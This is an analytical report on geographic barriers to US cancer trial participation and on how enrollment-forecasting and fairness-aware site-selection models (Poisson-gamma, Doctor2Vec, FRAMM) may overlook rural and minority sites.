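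But a site within an hour doesn't help a patient if it has no trial for their disease. Only 74% of older Americans live within an hour of a site with at least 100 open trials, and in twelve states, including Mississippi, West Virginia and New Mexico, most do not. Having many trials nearby matters more as treatments become more specialized. *When actionable genomic findings do not translate into treatment in precision oncology* notes that an uncommon mutation sharply narrows the list of relevant studies, so a genetic report can match a patient to a trial that is open only at a distant academic center.

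*Geographic Distribution of Clinical Trials for Advanced-Stage Cancer* (Swenson, Swenson et al., 2024) measured how far Americans lived from 701 trials that were recruiting in November 2022. About 82% lived within 30 miles of a trial for advanced breast, lung or prostate cancer, compared with 63% for colon cancer and 66% for pancreatic cancer. For breast cancer, the share fell to 75% among households with incomes under $25,000 and 57% among American Indians and Alaska Natives. Black Americans were slightly more likely than White Americans to live within 30 miles of a trial, so distance alone can't explain their low share of participants in cancer drug trials.

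Shriver and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion, finding that nearly 17% of Americans over 35 live more than 100 miles by road from a site that receives infrastructure funding from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main US funder of cancer research. Among people below the poverty line, the share is 20.2%. However, they counted only the main location of each community research program and left out more than 1,000 associated sites because many receive very little money. The 17% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people live far from a well-funded research center, but it overstates how many live far from a trial. Most of the authors work for the American Cancer Society and its lobbying arm, which want NCI to fund more places.

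Median income within a 30-minute drive of the 78 most active US cancer trial centers was $18,900 higher than in the average US county, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Equitable US Cancer Clinical Trial Center Access* (Lee, Bates and colleagues, 2024). Much of this gap would appear around any set of urban hospitals, because most counties are small and rural and the average county is poorer than the county where the average American lives. The paper is more useful for its list of hospitals that run few trials but are a short drive from large, diverse populations.

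Some US research is also becoming more concentrated. Clinical Research News' *Lung Cancer Trial Trends Show Geographic Concentration* (2026) reports that the number of US sites running phase 1 trials for the most common kind of lung cancer fell by 44% between 2020 and 2024, and that more of the work went to the 20 busiest sites, mostly in major cities. Phase 1 trials test new drugs for safety in small numbers of people, so they have always needed fewer sites than later trials, but they may be the only trials left for patients who have run out of standard treatments.

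Trial sites are also unevenly spread between countries. Abreu de Goes and colleagues note that the United States has more cancer trials than any other country. Even its rural patients therefore have options that patients in many countries lack. A patient whose country has no suitable site may need a visa, a place to stay and a way to pay a foreign hospital. But a sponsor can also recruit abroad and leave few places for Americans, as in the trials of the hemophilia drug fitusiran.

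### At the hospital

*Barriers to Clinical Trial Participation* (Mudaranthakam, Gajewski and colleagues, 2022) used screening logs to study whether patients who reach a hospital will find a trial there, which maps can't show. Screening logs are the records that staff keep of the patients they check for trials. These came from nine community hospitals and clinics, six rural and three urban, in the University of Kansas Cancer Center's outreach network between October 2014 and December 2020. For each patient with breast or lung cancer, staff recorded whether the site had a trial for them.

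| | Urban sites | Rural sites | Urban ÷ rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer patients with a trial available | 18.7% | 6.0% | 3.1 |
| Lung cancer patients with a trial available | 43.1% | 10.5% | 4.1 |

(The paper says that urban patients were 3.56 and 4.27 times more likely to have a trial, but it calculated those figures from rounded effect sizes, and the plain ratios are easier to interpret.)

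These large gaps occur among patients who have already reached a hospital that takes part in research. The study used the hospital's location, not the patient's home, so a farmer who drove to Kansas City counted as urban. Its rural sites were also in counties of roughly 28,000 to 54,000 people, and smaller places probably do worse. Even flawless matching software, if it searched only the trials open at these rural sites, could have found a trial for only about 6% of breast cancer patients.

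Patients often agree to join trials when asked. A 2021 meta-analysis by Joseph Unger and colleagues, reported in Physician's Weekly, pooled 35 studies in which 9,759 cancer patients were offered a place in a trial. It found that 55% agreed, with similar rates among Black and White patients. This counts against the idea that enrollment is low mainly because patients refuse. But everyone in these studies had already received an offer, so the 55% may not hold for people who would have to drive for three hours. Shriver and colleagues cite a survey of cancer survivors willing to join a trial, in which 23% would not travel farther than their usual clinic and only 30% would travel at least 90 minutes more.

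Studies of actual enrollment find a weaker effect. *Travel Time and Distance and Participation in Precision Oncology Trials* followed patients at a national cancer hospital in Tokyo. Of those living within 20 kilometers, 13% joined a trial matched to their tumor's genetics, compared with 8% of those living at least 100 kilometers away. *Access to Care and Healthcare Quality Metrics* found no difference in enrollment by distance at a cancer center in Utah. But *Bridging the distance in precision oncology* surveyed Japanese institutions, and 61% of respondents estimated that more than half of their eligible patients had missed a matched trial because the site was too far away.

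Distance seems to limit trial participation mostly by keeping patients from reaching a center in the first place. The Tokyo and Utah studies, like others of a single center's patients, leave out anyone who couldn't make the trip, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The Japanese survey includes patients whose doctors never referred them, but it relies on estimates by staff, many of whom may want more remote trials.

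### Rural patients who do enroll

Rural Americans die of cancer more often than people in large cities. Unger, Moseley and colleagues (2018), in *Geographic Distribution and Survival Outcomes for Rural Patients With Cancer*, asked whether this is still true when both groups get the same care, as they do in a trial. They compared survival among 36,995 patients in 44 trials run by the research network SWOG between 1986 and 2012, sorted into 17 groups by type and stage of cancer. Rural patients did worse in only one group, women with early breast cancer that lacked hormone receptors, where their risk of death was 27% higher than that of urban patients. With 17 comparisons, one such result could be chance. They also repeated the analysis with every possible cutoff between rural and urban on the county codes and found the same pattern.

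Equal care may well explain the equal outcomes, but the rural patients who joined these trials could also have been healthier or better off than their neighbors who did not. The study is therefore only moderate evidence that wider access would close the gap in deaths, but stronger evidence that sponsors need not avoid rural patients for fear of worse results.

In the same paper, 19.4% of participants in SWOG's trials were rural, which matches the rural share of Americans with cancer. SWOG is publicly funded and belongs to a program that supports research in community hospitals, which probably helped. Taking part can still be harder for rural patients. AACR's *The Long Road To Receiving Care* cites a 30-year analysis in which they traveled 2.5 times as far as urban patients to reach a trial. But SWOG's record suggests that rural underrepresentation depends on where sponsors open trials and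 isn't an unavoidable result of living far away.

### Close to a site but shut out

Geographic access means being able to reach a suitable site without unmanageable travel time or expense. Drive time is a proxy for this, and it can be a very poor one even when the map is accurate.

Every drive-time study would count a patient who lives 12 miles from a major cancer center as having access, even if that patient has no car and works for an hourly wage without paid leave. Shriver and colleagues found that more than 7 million people over 35 in poverty live in urban cores but more than 10 miles from the research sites they mapped, compared with about 4.8 million in all less urban areas combined. Ten miles can be a long trip by bus. Trial participation also takes time. *Withstanding the test of time for patients in oncology clinical trials* (Zhuo and Banerjee, 2026) discusses an analysis of 73 phase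 2 treatment plans, in which patients spent a median of two days a month on research activities. At that rate, this patient would lose two days' wages every month. In *Patient and Caregiver Reported Barriers to Cancer Clinical Trial Participation*, a scoping review (a broad survey of existing research), 73% of studies mentioned logistical barriers such as time, money and work, while 41% mentioned travel specifically. These are shares of studies, not patients, but they suggest that looking only at distance misses many barriers.

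A rural patient may live near a hospital that treats cancer but has no research staff, so measured distance to a trial depends on which sites are counted. When Shriver and colleagues add accredited cancer programs without NCI infrastructure funding to their map, the share of people more than 100 miles from a site drops from nearly 17% to 1.6%. But an accredited program may not have any open trials, so the 1.6% figure reflects only potential access. Kirkwood and colleagues report that about 10% of older Americans live in counties with cancer care but no trials. In the prostate study, half of the counties with a relevant specialist had no prostate trial. Such places are good candidates for new sites, but forecasts based on past enrollment would tend to rank them low.

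Opening a trial in a rural area takes coordinators, training and money. Community health centers, which serve many poor and uninsured patients, face the same problem. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Clinical Trial Site Enablement* (2025) said that about 40% of these centers take part in research and another 40% would like to, but that their staff are already overstretched. Thoelke and Knudsen argue that AI tools can take over much of the work, and report that active trial enrollment at Altru Health System, in North Dakota and Minnesota, rose by 175% after it joined their network. They give no starting number, and the network supplied trials as well as software, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

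Insurance can keep someone out of a trial even if they live across the street from a site. In the Kansas study, "insurance denial" was one of the reasons eligible patients did not take part. Insurers also influence which hospital a patient attends. *Oncology Organization and Oncologist Networks Under Medicare Advantage Plans* looked at private plans for older Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found that only 27.7% of regular plans in metropolitan counties, and 21.5% elsewhere, included an NCI-designated cancer center. The study measured ordinary cancer care, not trial enrollment, but patients are less likely to hear about a trial at a hospital they never visit.

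A closer site would solve the rural patient's problem, and it might solve the city patient's if it were on a bus route and open in the evening. It would not help someone who has geographic access but can't join because their insurer refuses to pay, and a sponsor that responded by opening more sites would waste its money.

### Bringing the trial to the patient

A decentralized trial moves some or all of its activities away from the main site. A doctor can check on side effects by video, a local laboratory can draw blood, a pharmacy can mail pills, and a nurse can give an injection at home. Most such trials are hybrids, in which patients still travel for some visits. These changes put a site within reach of more patients and may also make patients who are offered a place more likely to accept.

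The Mayo Clinic has taken this further than most hospitals. Its Cancer CARE Beyond Walls program, which the National Academies workshop discussed, gives patients a tablet to reach a doctor and nurse at any hour and sends health workers to treat them at home. Mayo has used the program to run a trial comparing injections of the cancer drug nivolumab at home and in a clinic. Cheryl Willman, who directs Mayo's cancer programs, said the model has met some resistance because it changes how hospitals get paid.

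These examples show that home treatment is feasible, but they are weaker evidence that it widens access. A convincing study would offer remote visits at some sites and not at others, then compare the share of participants who are rural or low-income. Counting the miles that patients save isn't enough, because urban patients may like video visits as much as rural patients do. If remote options mostly attract people who would have enrolled anyway, they make trials more convenient but not more representative.

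Poor internet access limits video visits where they would be most useful. *Travel-time barriers to specialized cancer care for adolescents and young adults* studied young Americans with acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a blood cancer, and found that 24% would have to travel at least an hour each way to a specialty center. Counties with lower internet access were more likely to be that far away. A phone call can replace some video visits, and home nursing doesn't depend on broadband, but it requires employing a nurse who can drive to remote homes.

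Other limits come from the treatments themselves. A local clinic can take a routine blood sample, but patients in the phase 2 trials that Zhuo and Banerjee discuss had a median of 13 separate blood draws a month. Because these patients had only about two research days a month, many of the draws probably fell on the same day, at set times after a dose, which is hard for a small laboratory to handle. Therapies that use re-engineered immune cells need a hospital that can collect and infuse the cells and treat dangerous reactions. Biopsies and complex scans also need equipment that many rural clinics lack.

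For these trials, sponsors and hospitals can still help with travel. AACR, a cancer research society, describes the case of Dennis Gruenhagen, a retired man in rural Wyoming who joined a trial at Mayo in Minnesota for a rare protein disorder and had to travel 680 miles every two weeks. Mayo arranged a ride from Chamberlain, South Dakota, so he had to drive only half the way, though that was still about 300 miles each way. He kept this up for about three years, until his disease was in complete remission, and said he couldn't have done it without the ride.

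## Choosing sites by predicted enrollment

Sponsors choose sites mainly by how many patients they expect each one to enroll, and how quickly. Models can make these forecasts more accurate, but they learn from past trials, and sponsors placed few of those in rural areas.

### Why sponsors worry about enrollment

Before choosing sites, a sponsor or its CRO assesses feasibility, usually by sending candidate sites a questionnaire about their patients, staff and competing trials. The MRCT Center's *Feasibility Decision Tree*, a guide to choosing sites for diverse enrollment, quotes a definition of the assessment's aim as "optimum project completion in terms of timelines, targets and cost", which doesn't include fair access to the trial.

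Applied Clinical Trials' *Benchmarking the Investigative Site Qualification Process* (2025) describes a Tufts survey of 290 sites. The questionnaire stage takes about a month, most of it spent waiting for a reply, and a site visit takes another month. Sites pay for their own qualification work, which Tufts estimates at $170 million worldwide in 2024. They reported winning two-thirds of the trials sponsors invited them to bid on. But Tufts found its respondents through ClinicalTrials.gov, so the survey left out clinics that have never run a trial, which probably get few invitations.

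Sponsors have good reason to choose sites carefully, though a site that enrolls poorly is more likely to waste money than to make a trial fail. In 2013 Tufts CSDD, the drug-development center at Tufts University, reported that 11% of sites in a typical trial enroll nobody and another 37% enroll fewer patients than planned. Even so, 89% of trials reached their enrollment goals, since other sites can make up the shortfall. *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), also from Tufts, found that most trials enrolled more patients than planned and finished sooner than expected.

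Sponsors seldom publish the cost of opening a site, but the waste can be considerable. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* cites an academic medical center where 260 of 837 terminated studies had enrolled at most one person. Low enrollment in the studies that closed in a single year cost about $1 million. According to *The Need and Opportunity for a New Paradigm in Clinical Trial Execution*, in Applied Clinical Trials, sites that enroll a few patients can cost more than those that enroll none because the sponsor has to keep supplying them.

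Opening a site is also slow, especially when the site is new to the sponsor. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports another Tufts survey in which finding, selecting and starting up a site took an average of 25.7 weeks for sites the sponsor already knew and 35.6 weeks for new ones. *Challenges and Opportunities in Developing an Oncology Clinical Trial Network* describes a cancer trial at US veterans' hospitals in which sites took an average of 10 months just to hire a coordinator.

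Each site also enrolls fewer patients than it used to. CTTI (2026) cites Tufts figures showing that the average pivotal phase 3 trial grew from 65 sites and 597 patients in 2015 to 106 sites and 737 patients in 2025. The average number of patients per site fell from about nine to seven, so a sponsor gets fewer patients for the fixed cost of opening a site.

### How models forecast enrollment

The simplest forecast needs no AI. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Enrollment Forecast for Clinical Trials at the Portfolio Planning Phase*, explain that drug companies often start from the average number of patients enrolled per site per month in earlier trials:

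**months needed = planned patients ÷ (number of sites × patients per site per month)**

A trial that needs 400 patients will take 16 months if each of its 50 sites enrolls a steady 0.5 patients a month. In practice, enrollment varies widely between sites. Some enroll nobody and 13% exceed their targets, according to Tufts CSDD.

The Poisson-gamma model allows for these differences. Anisimov and Austin (2022) use it to plan trials at the drug company Amgen in *Modeling Restricted Enrollment and Optimal Cost-Efficient Design in Multicenter Clinical Trials*. The model assumes that patients arrive at each site at random, at a constant average monthly rate λ (a Poisson process). The rates vary between sites according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with parameters α and β and mean α ÷ β. Planners estimate α and β from past trials or expert opinion.

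Once a site has enrolled *n* patients in *t* months, Bayes' rule updates the curve. The original curve is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), and the chance of seeing *n* patients in *t* months is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λt). Multiplying them gives another gamma curve, with α + *n* in place of α and β + *t* in place of β. Its mean is the site's new score:

**expected patients per month = (α + n) ÷ (β + t)**

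Every site starts with an imaginary record of α patients enrolled in β months, which its real results gradually outweigh. With α = 2 and β = 4, a site that enrolled 12 patients in 12 months scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875 patients a month. This is a little below its actual rate of 1 because a good record is usually partly luck. An untried site scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, the average for all sites.

The model treats an untried site as average, which is reasonable when nobody knows anything else about it. But a sponsor who picks the higher score will always choose the experienced site, even though the model implies about a one-in-six chance that the untried site would enroll patients faster.

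Machine-learning models use many more variables. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Recruitment Prediction in Clinical Trial Design*, Liu, Allen and colleagues (2021) used records of 7,542 trials from Medidata, a trial software company. Their model predicts each site's monthly enrollment from about 90 features, including the disease, the country and past enrollment at the site and in similar trials. Where a site had no relevant history, the researchers generally substituted an average for a broader group, such as all trials of the same disease.

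On trials the model had not seen, its forecast of total enrollment was off by 64 patients on average, compared with 120 for a forecast from historical averages. An error of 64 is still large, because trials in the dataset averaged only about 160 patients. Errors at individual sites can also cancel out across a trial, so the result doesn't show how well the model ranks sites.

Biswal, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Doctor2Vec*, tried to predict how well individual doctors would enroll patients in a given trial. They used data from IQVIA, a large CRO, on 2,609 trials and 25,894 doctors, along with insurance claims for 430,239 patients. Their model works in four steps:

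1. It turns each patient's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions into a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. It stores the vectors of a doctor's patients as a record of that doctor's experience.
3. It turns the trial's description and eligibility criteria into another vector, and uses this to give more weight to the patients who are most relevant to the trial.
4. It combines the weighted patients with facts about the doctor and the trial to predict an enrollment rate.

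The same doctor can therefore get very different forecasts for different trials. The investigator in one of the Alzheimer's trials had been treating cancer. Doctor2Vec gave more weight to this doctor's neurological patients and predicted an enrollment rate of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rival model predicted 0.45, and the true rate was 0.62.

Across all trials, Doctor2Vec scored 0.861 out of 1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of classification. The best competing method scored 0.792, and the usual industry method, which uses the median enrollment rate for the field of medicine, scored 0.571. Biswal and colleagues also trained the model on 1,443 US trials and tested it on 47 in South Africa, where it did just as well.

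This approach could help rural doctors because it rates them on the patients they treat, not only the trials they have run. However, the enrollment data covered only doctors who had taken part in trials, and Biswal and colleagues scaled each doctor's enrollment rate against the rates of others in the same trial. Their tests therefore never compared doctors chosen by sponsors with doctors sponsors had passed over.

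*FRAMM* (Theodorou, Glass and colleagues, 2023), which three of Doctor2Vec's creators co-wrote, later tested Doctor2Vec on the more practical task of picking 5 of 20 candidate sites for each trial. Doctor2Vec's picks enrolled 47.5% as many patients as the best possible five sites, compared with 37.9% for random picks. A sponsor would welcome about a quarter more patients than random selection provides, but a model that captures less than half of the possible enrollment is a weak reason to rule out any particular clinic.

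### Untried sites counted as failures

Researchers know how many patients a site enrolled in a trial only if the site took part. In *Clinical trial site matching with improved diversity using fair policy learning*, Srinivasa, Qian and colleagues (2022) used IQVIA data on 4,264 trials and 31,836 investigators to build a list of 20 or 100 candidates for each trial. When too few investigators had taken part to fill the list, they added others from the general pool and set their enrollment to zero. Theodorou and colleagues did the same with 33,323 sites. Both teams used this method even though they aimed to make site selection more diverse.

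An enrollment count of zero is informative only if the site opened and looked for patients. In the Poisson-gamma example, a site that tried for 12 months and enrolled nobody scores 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125, while a site that was never part of the trial should score 0.5. If a developer records the untried site as having enrolled zero patients over the same 12 months, its score also falls to 0.125, even though there is no new evidence about it.

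Giving randomly drawn sites an enrollment of zero is defensible. Film and shopping recommenders often use the same technique, called negative sampling, and a site drawn at random from a large pool is usually a bad choice for a particular trial. A skin clinic would enroll nobody in a lung cancer trial. But a community cancer clinic that could have enrolled well gets the same zero. Theodorou and colleagues also include each site's coordinates among its features, so a model trained on such labels could learn that certain places enroll nobody, though they don't test for this.

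When more investigators had taken part than the list could hold, both papers kept those who had enrolled the most patients. Srinivasa and colleagues say that ranking all 31,836 investigators for every trial is unnecessary, since in practice the choice usually starts from a list of relevant candidates. That is true, but whoever draws up that list then makes much of the decision. If sponsors also draw their lists from past top enrollers, the model can't select an untried clinic, because it chooses only from the list.

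### How selection creates its own evidence

Suppose a sponsor must choose one site for each of two successive trials. Each trial recruits for 12 months, and the sponsor picks the site with the higher Poisson-gamma score. The candidates are a city hospital that has enrolled 12 patients in 12 months and a rural clinic with no enrollment history. The hospital will keep enrolling 1 patient a month, and the clinic could enroll 1.25, although nobody knows the clinic's rate.

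| | City hospital | Rural clinic | Rural clinic if labeled zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first trial | 0.929 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After the second trial | 0.950 | 0.5 | 0.071 |

The sponsor picks the hospital for the first trial, and the 12 patients it enrolls raise its score to 26 ÷ 28, or 0.929, which makes it look like an even better choice for the second trial. The clinic is the better site, but it is never chosen, so it produces no enrollment data that would show this. The model's forecasts for the hospital are fairly accurate and improving when compared with its results, so an ordinary test of the model wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the developer also labels the clinic as zero each time the sponsor passes it over, the clinic's score falls each time.

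Poor enrollment at the hospital wouldn't necessarily change the choice either. Even if the hospital enrolled nobody in the first trial, its score would fall only to 14 ÷ 28, or 0.5, the same as the clinic's.

Real site selection is less rigid than this. In Clinical Leader (2017), Ken Getz of Tufts says that new investigators with no track record seem to be common, and that they leave companies' site databases incomplete. Zhong and colleagues, who work at AbbVie, describe a database in which 17 large drug companies pool their sites' histories. This can help a clinic that does well for one company attract the others, but none of the 17 will find a record for a clinic with no history.

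### Does maximizing enrollment exclude rural sites?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Site-selection models rank sites by how many patients they are likely to enroll.
2. The forecasts favor sites that have enrolled many patients before or that treat many patients with the disease.
3. Rural sites have run fewer trials and treat fewer patients.
4. Sponsors open the sites at the top of the ranking.
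5. Rural patients are less likely to join a trial that has no site near them.

If all five are true, a sponsor who maximizes predicted enrollment will leave out rural patients, even if nobody intends it.

The first premise fits the published models well. Before adding any diversity goal, Srinivasa and colleagues reward their model for patients enrolled at sites it picks and penalize it for those enrolled at sites it leaves out.

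The second premise is less certain. In the model by Liu and colleagues, the five most influential features included disease, country and broad historical averages, but not the site's own record. A site without a history could get a middling forecast rather than a very low one. Zero labels and lists of past top enrollers make the premise much more likely to hold, but developers could drop both.

As for the third, rural areas clearly have fewer trials, and a small hospital will usually treat fewer patients with any one disease. But this doesn't mean that it is bad at recruiting them. *The generalisability of randomised clinical trials* examined a breast cancer trial whose sites enrolled 35% of their eligible patients. The share varied from 7% to 63% between sites, but it didn't differ between high-volume and low-volume hospitals. *Factors Associated With the Acceleration of Patient Enrollment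 in Clinical Studies* covered 106 research centers, and its counts imply that 40% of the urban centers enrolled nobody, compared with 22% of the others. (These centers averaged more than 600 beds, so few of them can have been small rural hospitals.)

A small hospital that enrolls the same share of its patients as a large one still enrolls fewer people in total. A sponsor who wants the most patients from a fixed number of sites will rank it lower, which is correct by that standard. Better forecasts can raise the ranking of a rural clinic that a model has underrated, but not of one that will enroll only three patients.

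The fourth premise matters most in small trials. A sponsor can fill 10 places from the leading academic centers, but to fill 100 it has to go further down the list. Leading centers can also run out of room for new trials. McKelvey, Guidry and colleagues (2026), in a paper on lung cancer trials, mention site saturation as one factor pushing trials out of the United States. Saturation gives sponsors a reason to try new American sites, though some seem to go abroad instead. The fifth premise is plausible for most trials but weaker for those that offer remote visits or help with travel.

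Sponsors can reply that slow sites delay treatments for everyone, including rural patients. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* cites estimates that 6% to 29% of trials end early for lack of participants, and that each day of delay costs a company between $600,000 and $8 million. (The higher figure comes to nearly $3 billion a year, so it can apply only to a best-selling drug.)

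But a slow site delays a trial only if it replaces a faster one. Anisimov and Austin explain that in most trials, sites have no individual enrollment limits and all compete to enroll patients. Adding a site can therefore only speed up recruitment, even if that site enrolls few patients. The obstacle to adding a slow site is the cost of opening it.

Even replacing some of the faster sites need not cause much delay. Suppose a trial of the current average size, with 737 patients and 106 sites, enrolls 0.875 patients a month at each site. Recruitment takes just under eight months. If the sponsor replaces 10 of these sites with untried ones that enroll 0.5 patients a month, recruitment takes about 10 days longer, or two weeks longer if the new sites also open 10 weeks late. Ten days would cost the sponsor $6 million even at the lower estimate, which helps explain why sponsors don't do this more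 often. For patients waiting for the drug, though, the delay is small compared with the benefit of finding out which of the new sites are good.

Sponsors can also help new sites do better. In the study of 106 centers, 88% of those with an active research coordinator enrolled at least one patient, compared with 58% of those without. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* reports that academic trials opened sites in a median of 133 days when they used a full support program, and 191 days when they lacked the staff who guide sites through the process. IQVIA's *Accelerating clinical trial enrollment with Site Enrollment and Engagement Leads* claims that enrollment rises about 30% at sites that get the company's support staff. IQVIA is promoting its own service, and neither of the other comparisons was randomized. But all three suggest that a site's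 record depends partly on how much help it had, so a model that treats the record as a fixed trait will underrate clinics that have had no help.

Another objection is that people were overlooking rural sites long before they used models. Sponsors have favored academic centers where they know the investigators, and MRCT Center notes that investigators routinely overestimate how many patients they can recruit. A model that uses insurance claims could find a busy clinic with no industry ties, much as Merck's registry search found an investigator the company didn't know. This is plausible, but neither Biswal and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report separate results for rural sites, so their studies can't show whether models choose more rural sites than people do.

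Vendors' evidence doesn't settle the question either. ConcertAI's *AI-enabled clinical trial framework for end-to-end site recommendation and enrollment projection* describes a commercial system that ranks sites on several criteria, including any diversity requirements the user enters, and then simulates enrollment 1,000 times. The company tested it on 54 trials of breast, lung and colorectal cancer by comparing its output with the trials' own plans. The system tended to recommend more sites for trials that had planned more (rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.73). But a system could recommend the right number of sites and still choose the wrong ones, and this test wouldn't detect the error.

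The sponsor of GRACE, a trial of an HIV treatment, searched for overlooked sites without using AI. It wanted to enroll women of color, so it changed its feasibility questionnaire to look for sites with a history of treating them, whether or not those sites had done research before. It then paired less experienced sites with more experienced ones and required sites to enroll a certain number of women before any men. MRCT Center describes the sponsor's support as a major reason the trial enrolled a diverse group. A forecasting model could similarly count the patients a clinic treats in the clinic's favor and treat a missing trial history as unknown.

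## Adding diversity to the site-selection objective

A sponsor can also change what its model maximizes. Two methods, both built on IQVIA's data, add a reward for racial and ethnic diversity to the usual reward for enrollment. Srinivasa and colleagues released the first in 2022. Theodorou and colleagues released the second, FRAMM, as a preprint in 2023, then in a journal in March 2024. Both are now fairly old, and their creators tested them only on past trials. But they give diversity an explicit weight, so anyone can work out which sites their rewards favor.

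### Fair policy learning

The 2022 method picks a fixed number of investigators from a list of candidates, such as 10 out of 20. It learns from past trials by trial and error:

1. A neural network scores each candidate, using the trial's features (such as its disease, phase and eligibility criteria) and the diagnoses on the investigator's past insurance claims.
2. The program draws a random ranking in which candidates with higher scores tend to come near the top. The randomness makes it try selections that it would otherwise never consider.
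3. It takes the top 10 and calculates a reward from their actual enrollment and their racial makeup.
4. It adjusts the network so that selections with high rewards become more likely, and repeats the process.

The reward has two parts:

**reward = enrollment utility + λ × entropy**

Enrollment utility is the number of patients enrolled at the chosen sites minus the number enrolled at the other candidates. The sponsor sets λ (lambda), which determines how much diversity counts. Entropy measures how evenly a population is spread across groups:

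**entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + … + p₆ × ln p₆)**

Here p₁ to p₆ are the shares of six groups: White, Hispanic, Black, Asian, mixed and other. Entropy is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum, ln 6 (about 1.79), if all six groups are the same size.

An existing fairness method for rankings is based on exposure, the attention an item gets from its position. In site selection, a chosen site has an exposure of 1 and any other site has 0. The method applies a penalty when a larger group gets more exposure, relative to its merit, than a smaller one. It does not penalize the reverse, because when each item belongs to a single group, the reward for high scores already protects the larger group. But a trial site serves several groups. A set of sites that enroll many patients, few of them from the majority, can receive the full enrollment reward and no penalty while leaving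 the majority underrepresented.

Srinivasa and colleagues illustrate this with five sites that each enroll 100 patients, from which the model must choose one. On average, the four groups make up 54%, 21%, 15% and 10% of patients. Site 4 comes closest to these shares, with 55%, 18%, 15% and 12%, but it incurs a small penalty because its largest group is slightly overrepresented. Site 1 has 20%, 35%, 25% and 20% and incurs no penalty, so the exposure-based method chooses it. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to entropy. Site 1 has an entropy of 1.36 and site 4 has 1.18, so the new reward also leads the model to choose site 1.

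The researchers trained their model on trials that began before 2020 and tested it on 480 later ones. When picking 10 of 20 candidate sites, it achieved about 73% of the highest possible enrollment without the diversity reward and 70% with it. The exposure-based method achieved 68%, with almost the same entropy. With 100 candidates, the new method achieved 40% and the exposure-based method 31%, but the exposure-based method had higher entropy (1.35, compared with 1.30). The new reward therefore reduces enrollment less than the exposure-based method does, but it doesn't always produce more diversity.

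A more serious problem is that the 2022 method averages the racial makeup of the chosen sites without weighting them by enrollment. In one of its two case studies, a trial of a drug to prevent COVID-19, a Houston site that enrolled 8 people counts as much toward diversity as a Little Rock site that enrolled 216. The table shows the results of both case studies when the researchers set λ to 4 and the model replaced five of its ten sites. The Black and Hispanic numbers come from multiplying each site's enrollment by the shares the paper assigns to it.

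| Trial | Sites | Participants | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for colorectal cancer | Five dropped | 591 | 55 | 24 |
| | Five added | 367 | 71 | 75 |
| COVID-19 prevention | Five dropped | 413 | 77 | 51 |
| | Five added | 72 | 24 | 15 |

In the colorectal cancer study, adding diversity to the objective reduced enrollment by 224 participants but brought in more Black and Hispanic patients. In the COVID-19 trial, the selection intended to be more diverse would have enrolled about 53 fewer Black and 36 fewer Hispanic participants. One of the sites it dropped was in a part of Miami that is 87% Hispanic.

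### FRAMM

FRAMM uses the same basic reward but weights each site's racial makeup by its enrollment, so the entropy describes the pooled participants. It also divides the enrollment utility by the total enrollment at all candidate sites, which makes λ mean roughly the same thing in large and small trials.

Its other main addition is a way to handle missing data. FRAMM uses four kinds of information about a site: basic facts such as specialty and location, recent diagnoses, recent prescriptions, and enrollment in past trials. Many sites lack at least one of these, and Theodorou and colleagues say that gaps are more common at sites with more minority patients. Instead of guessing what is missing, FRAMM works around it:

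1. It turns each available kind of information into a list of 128 numbers.
2. It compares each list with a similar description of the trial to decide how much weight to give it.
3. It sets the weight of anything missing to exactly zero, and the remaining weights still add up to 1.
4. It combines the weighted lists into one description of the site, which it then scores.

A clinic without an enrollment history is judged on the other three kinds of data, each with a weight of one-third if all four would otherwise have counted equally. This is better than treating the missing history as a record of failure, although sites added to fill out a trial's list still had an enrollment of zero in the training data.

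To prepare the model for missing data, the researchers made 10 copies of each training trial and hid each kind of information 20% of the time. The sites FRAMM chose then captured 48.8% of the highest possible enrollment, up from 42.8% without this step, though its lead over Doctor2Vec's 47.5% is within the margin of error. In a harder test, with every site's enrollment history removed, FRAMM did clearly better than versions trained on complete data. However, real data isn't missing at random, and if clinics that serve poor patients tend to lack several kinds of data at once, FRAMM may do worse on them than it did in these tests.

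FRAMM's best-known result is a 9% gain in diversity at similar enrollment. Diversity is measured by entropy here, so this does not mean 9% more minority patients. The gain is the largest the researchers found over the exposure-based method when each picked 5 of 10 sites. Compared with Doctor2Vec, FRAMM raised estimated Hispanic enrollment by up to 14%, Black enrollment by up to 27% and Asian enrollment by up to 60%.

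The paper also describes one randomly selected trial, for relapsing multiple sclerosis, with five sites to be selected from 20 candidates. Doctor2Vec's five sites enrolled 58 patients, of whom an estimated 56.1% were White and 18.1% Black. FRAMM chose Tacoma and Cleveland instead of Tucson and Knoxville. Its five sites enrolled 61 patients, 45.9% White and 26.2% Black, and entropy rose from 1.240 to 1.362.

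FRAMM could improve on both counts here because Doctor2Vec had selected poor sites. The five busiest candidate sites enrolled 86 patients. Based on the paper's site figures, about 15 of them would have been Black, 7 Hispanic and 54 White, compared with 16, 9 and 28 at FRAMM's sites. No model could have identified the five busiest sites in advance, so this isn't a fair test of FRAMM. But it shows that entropy can rise a lot mainly because a trial enrolls fewer White patients.

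### What entropy leaves out

Entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares of a trial, regardless of their shares of the patient population. About 11% of US cancer patients are Black. If patients are divided only into Black and everyone else, a cancer trial that matches this share has an entropy of 0.35, while one that is half Black has the maximum, 0.69. Entropy also doesn't depend on which group has which share, so a trial that is 89% Black and 11% White scores the same as one that is 89% White and 11% Black. The choice of categories affects the score too. With six categories, including "other", the highest score requires a sixth of participants to be "other".

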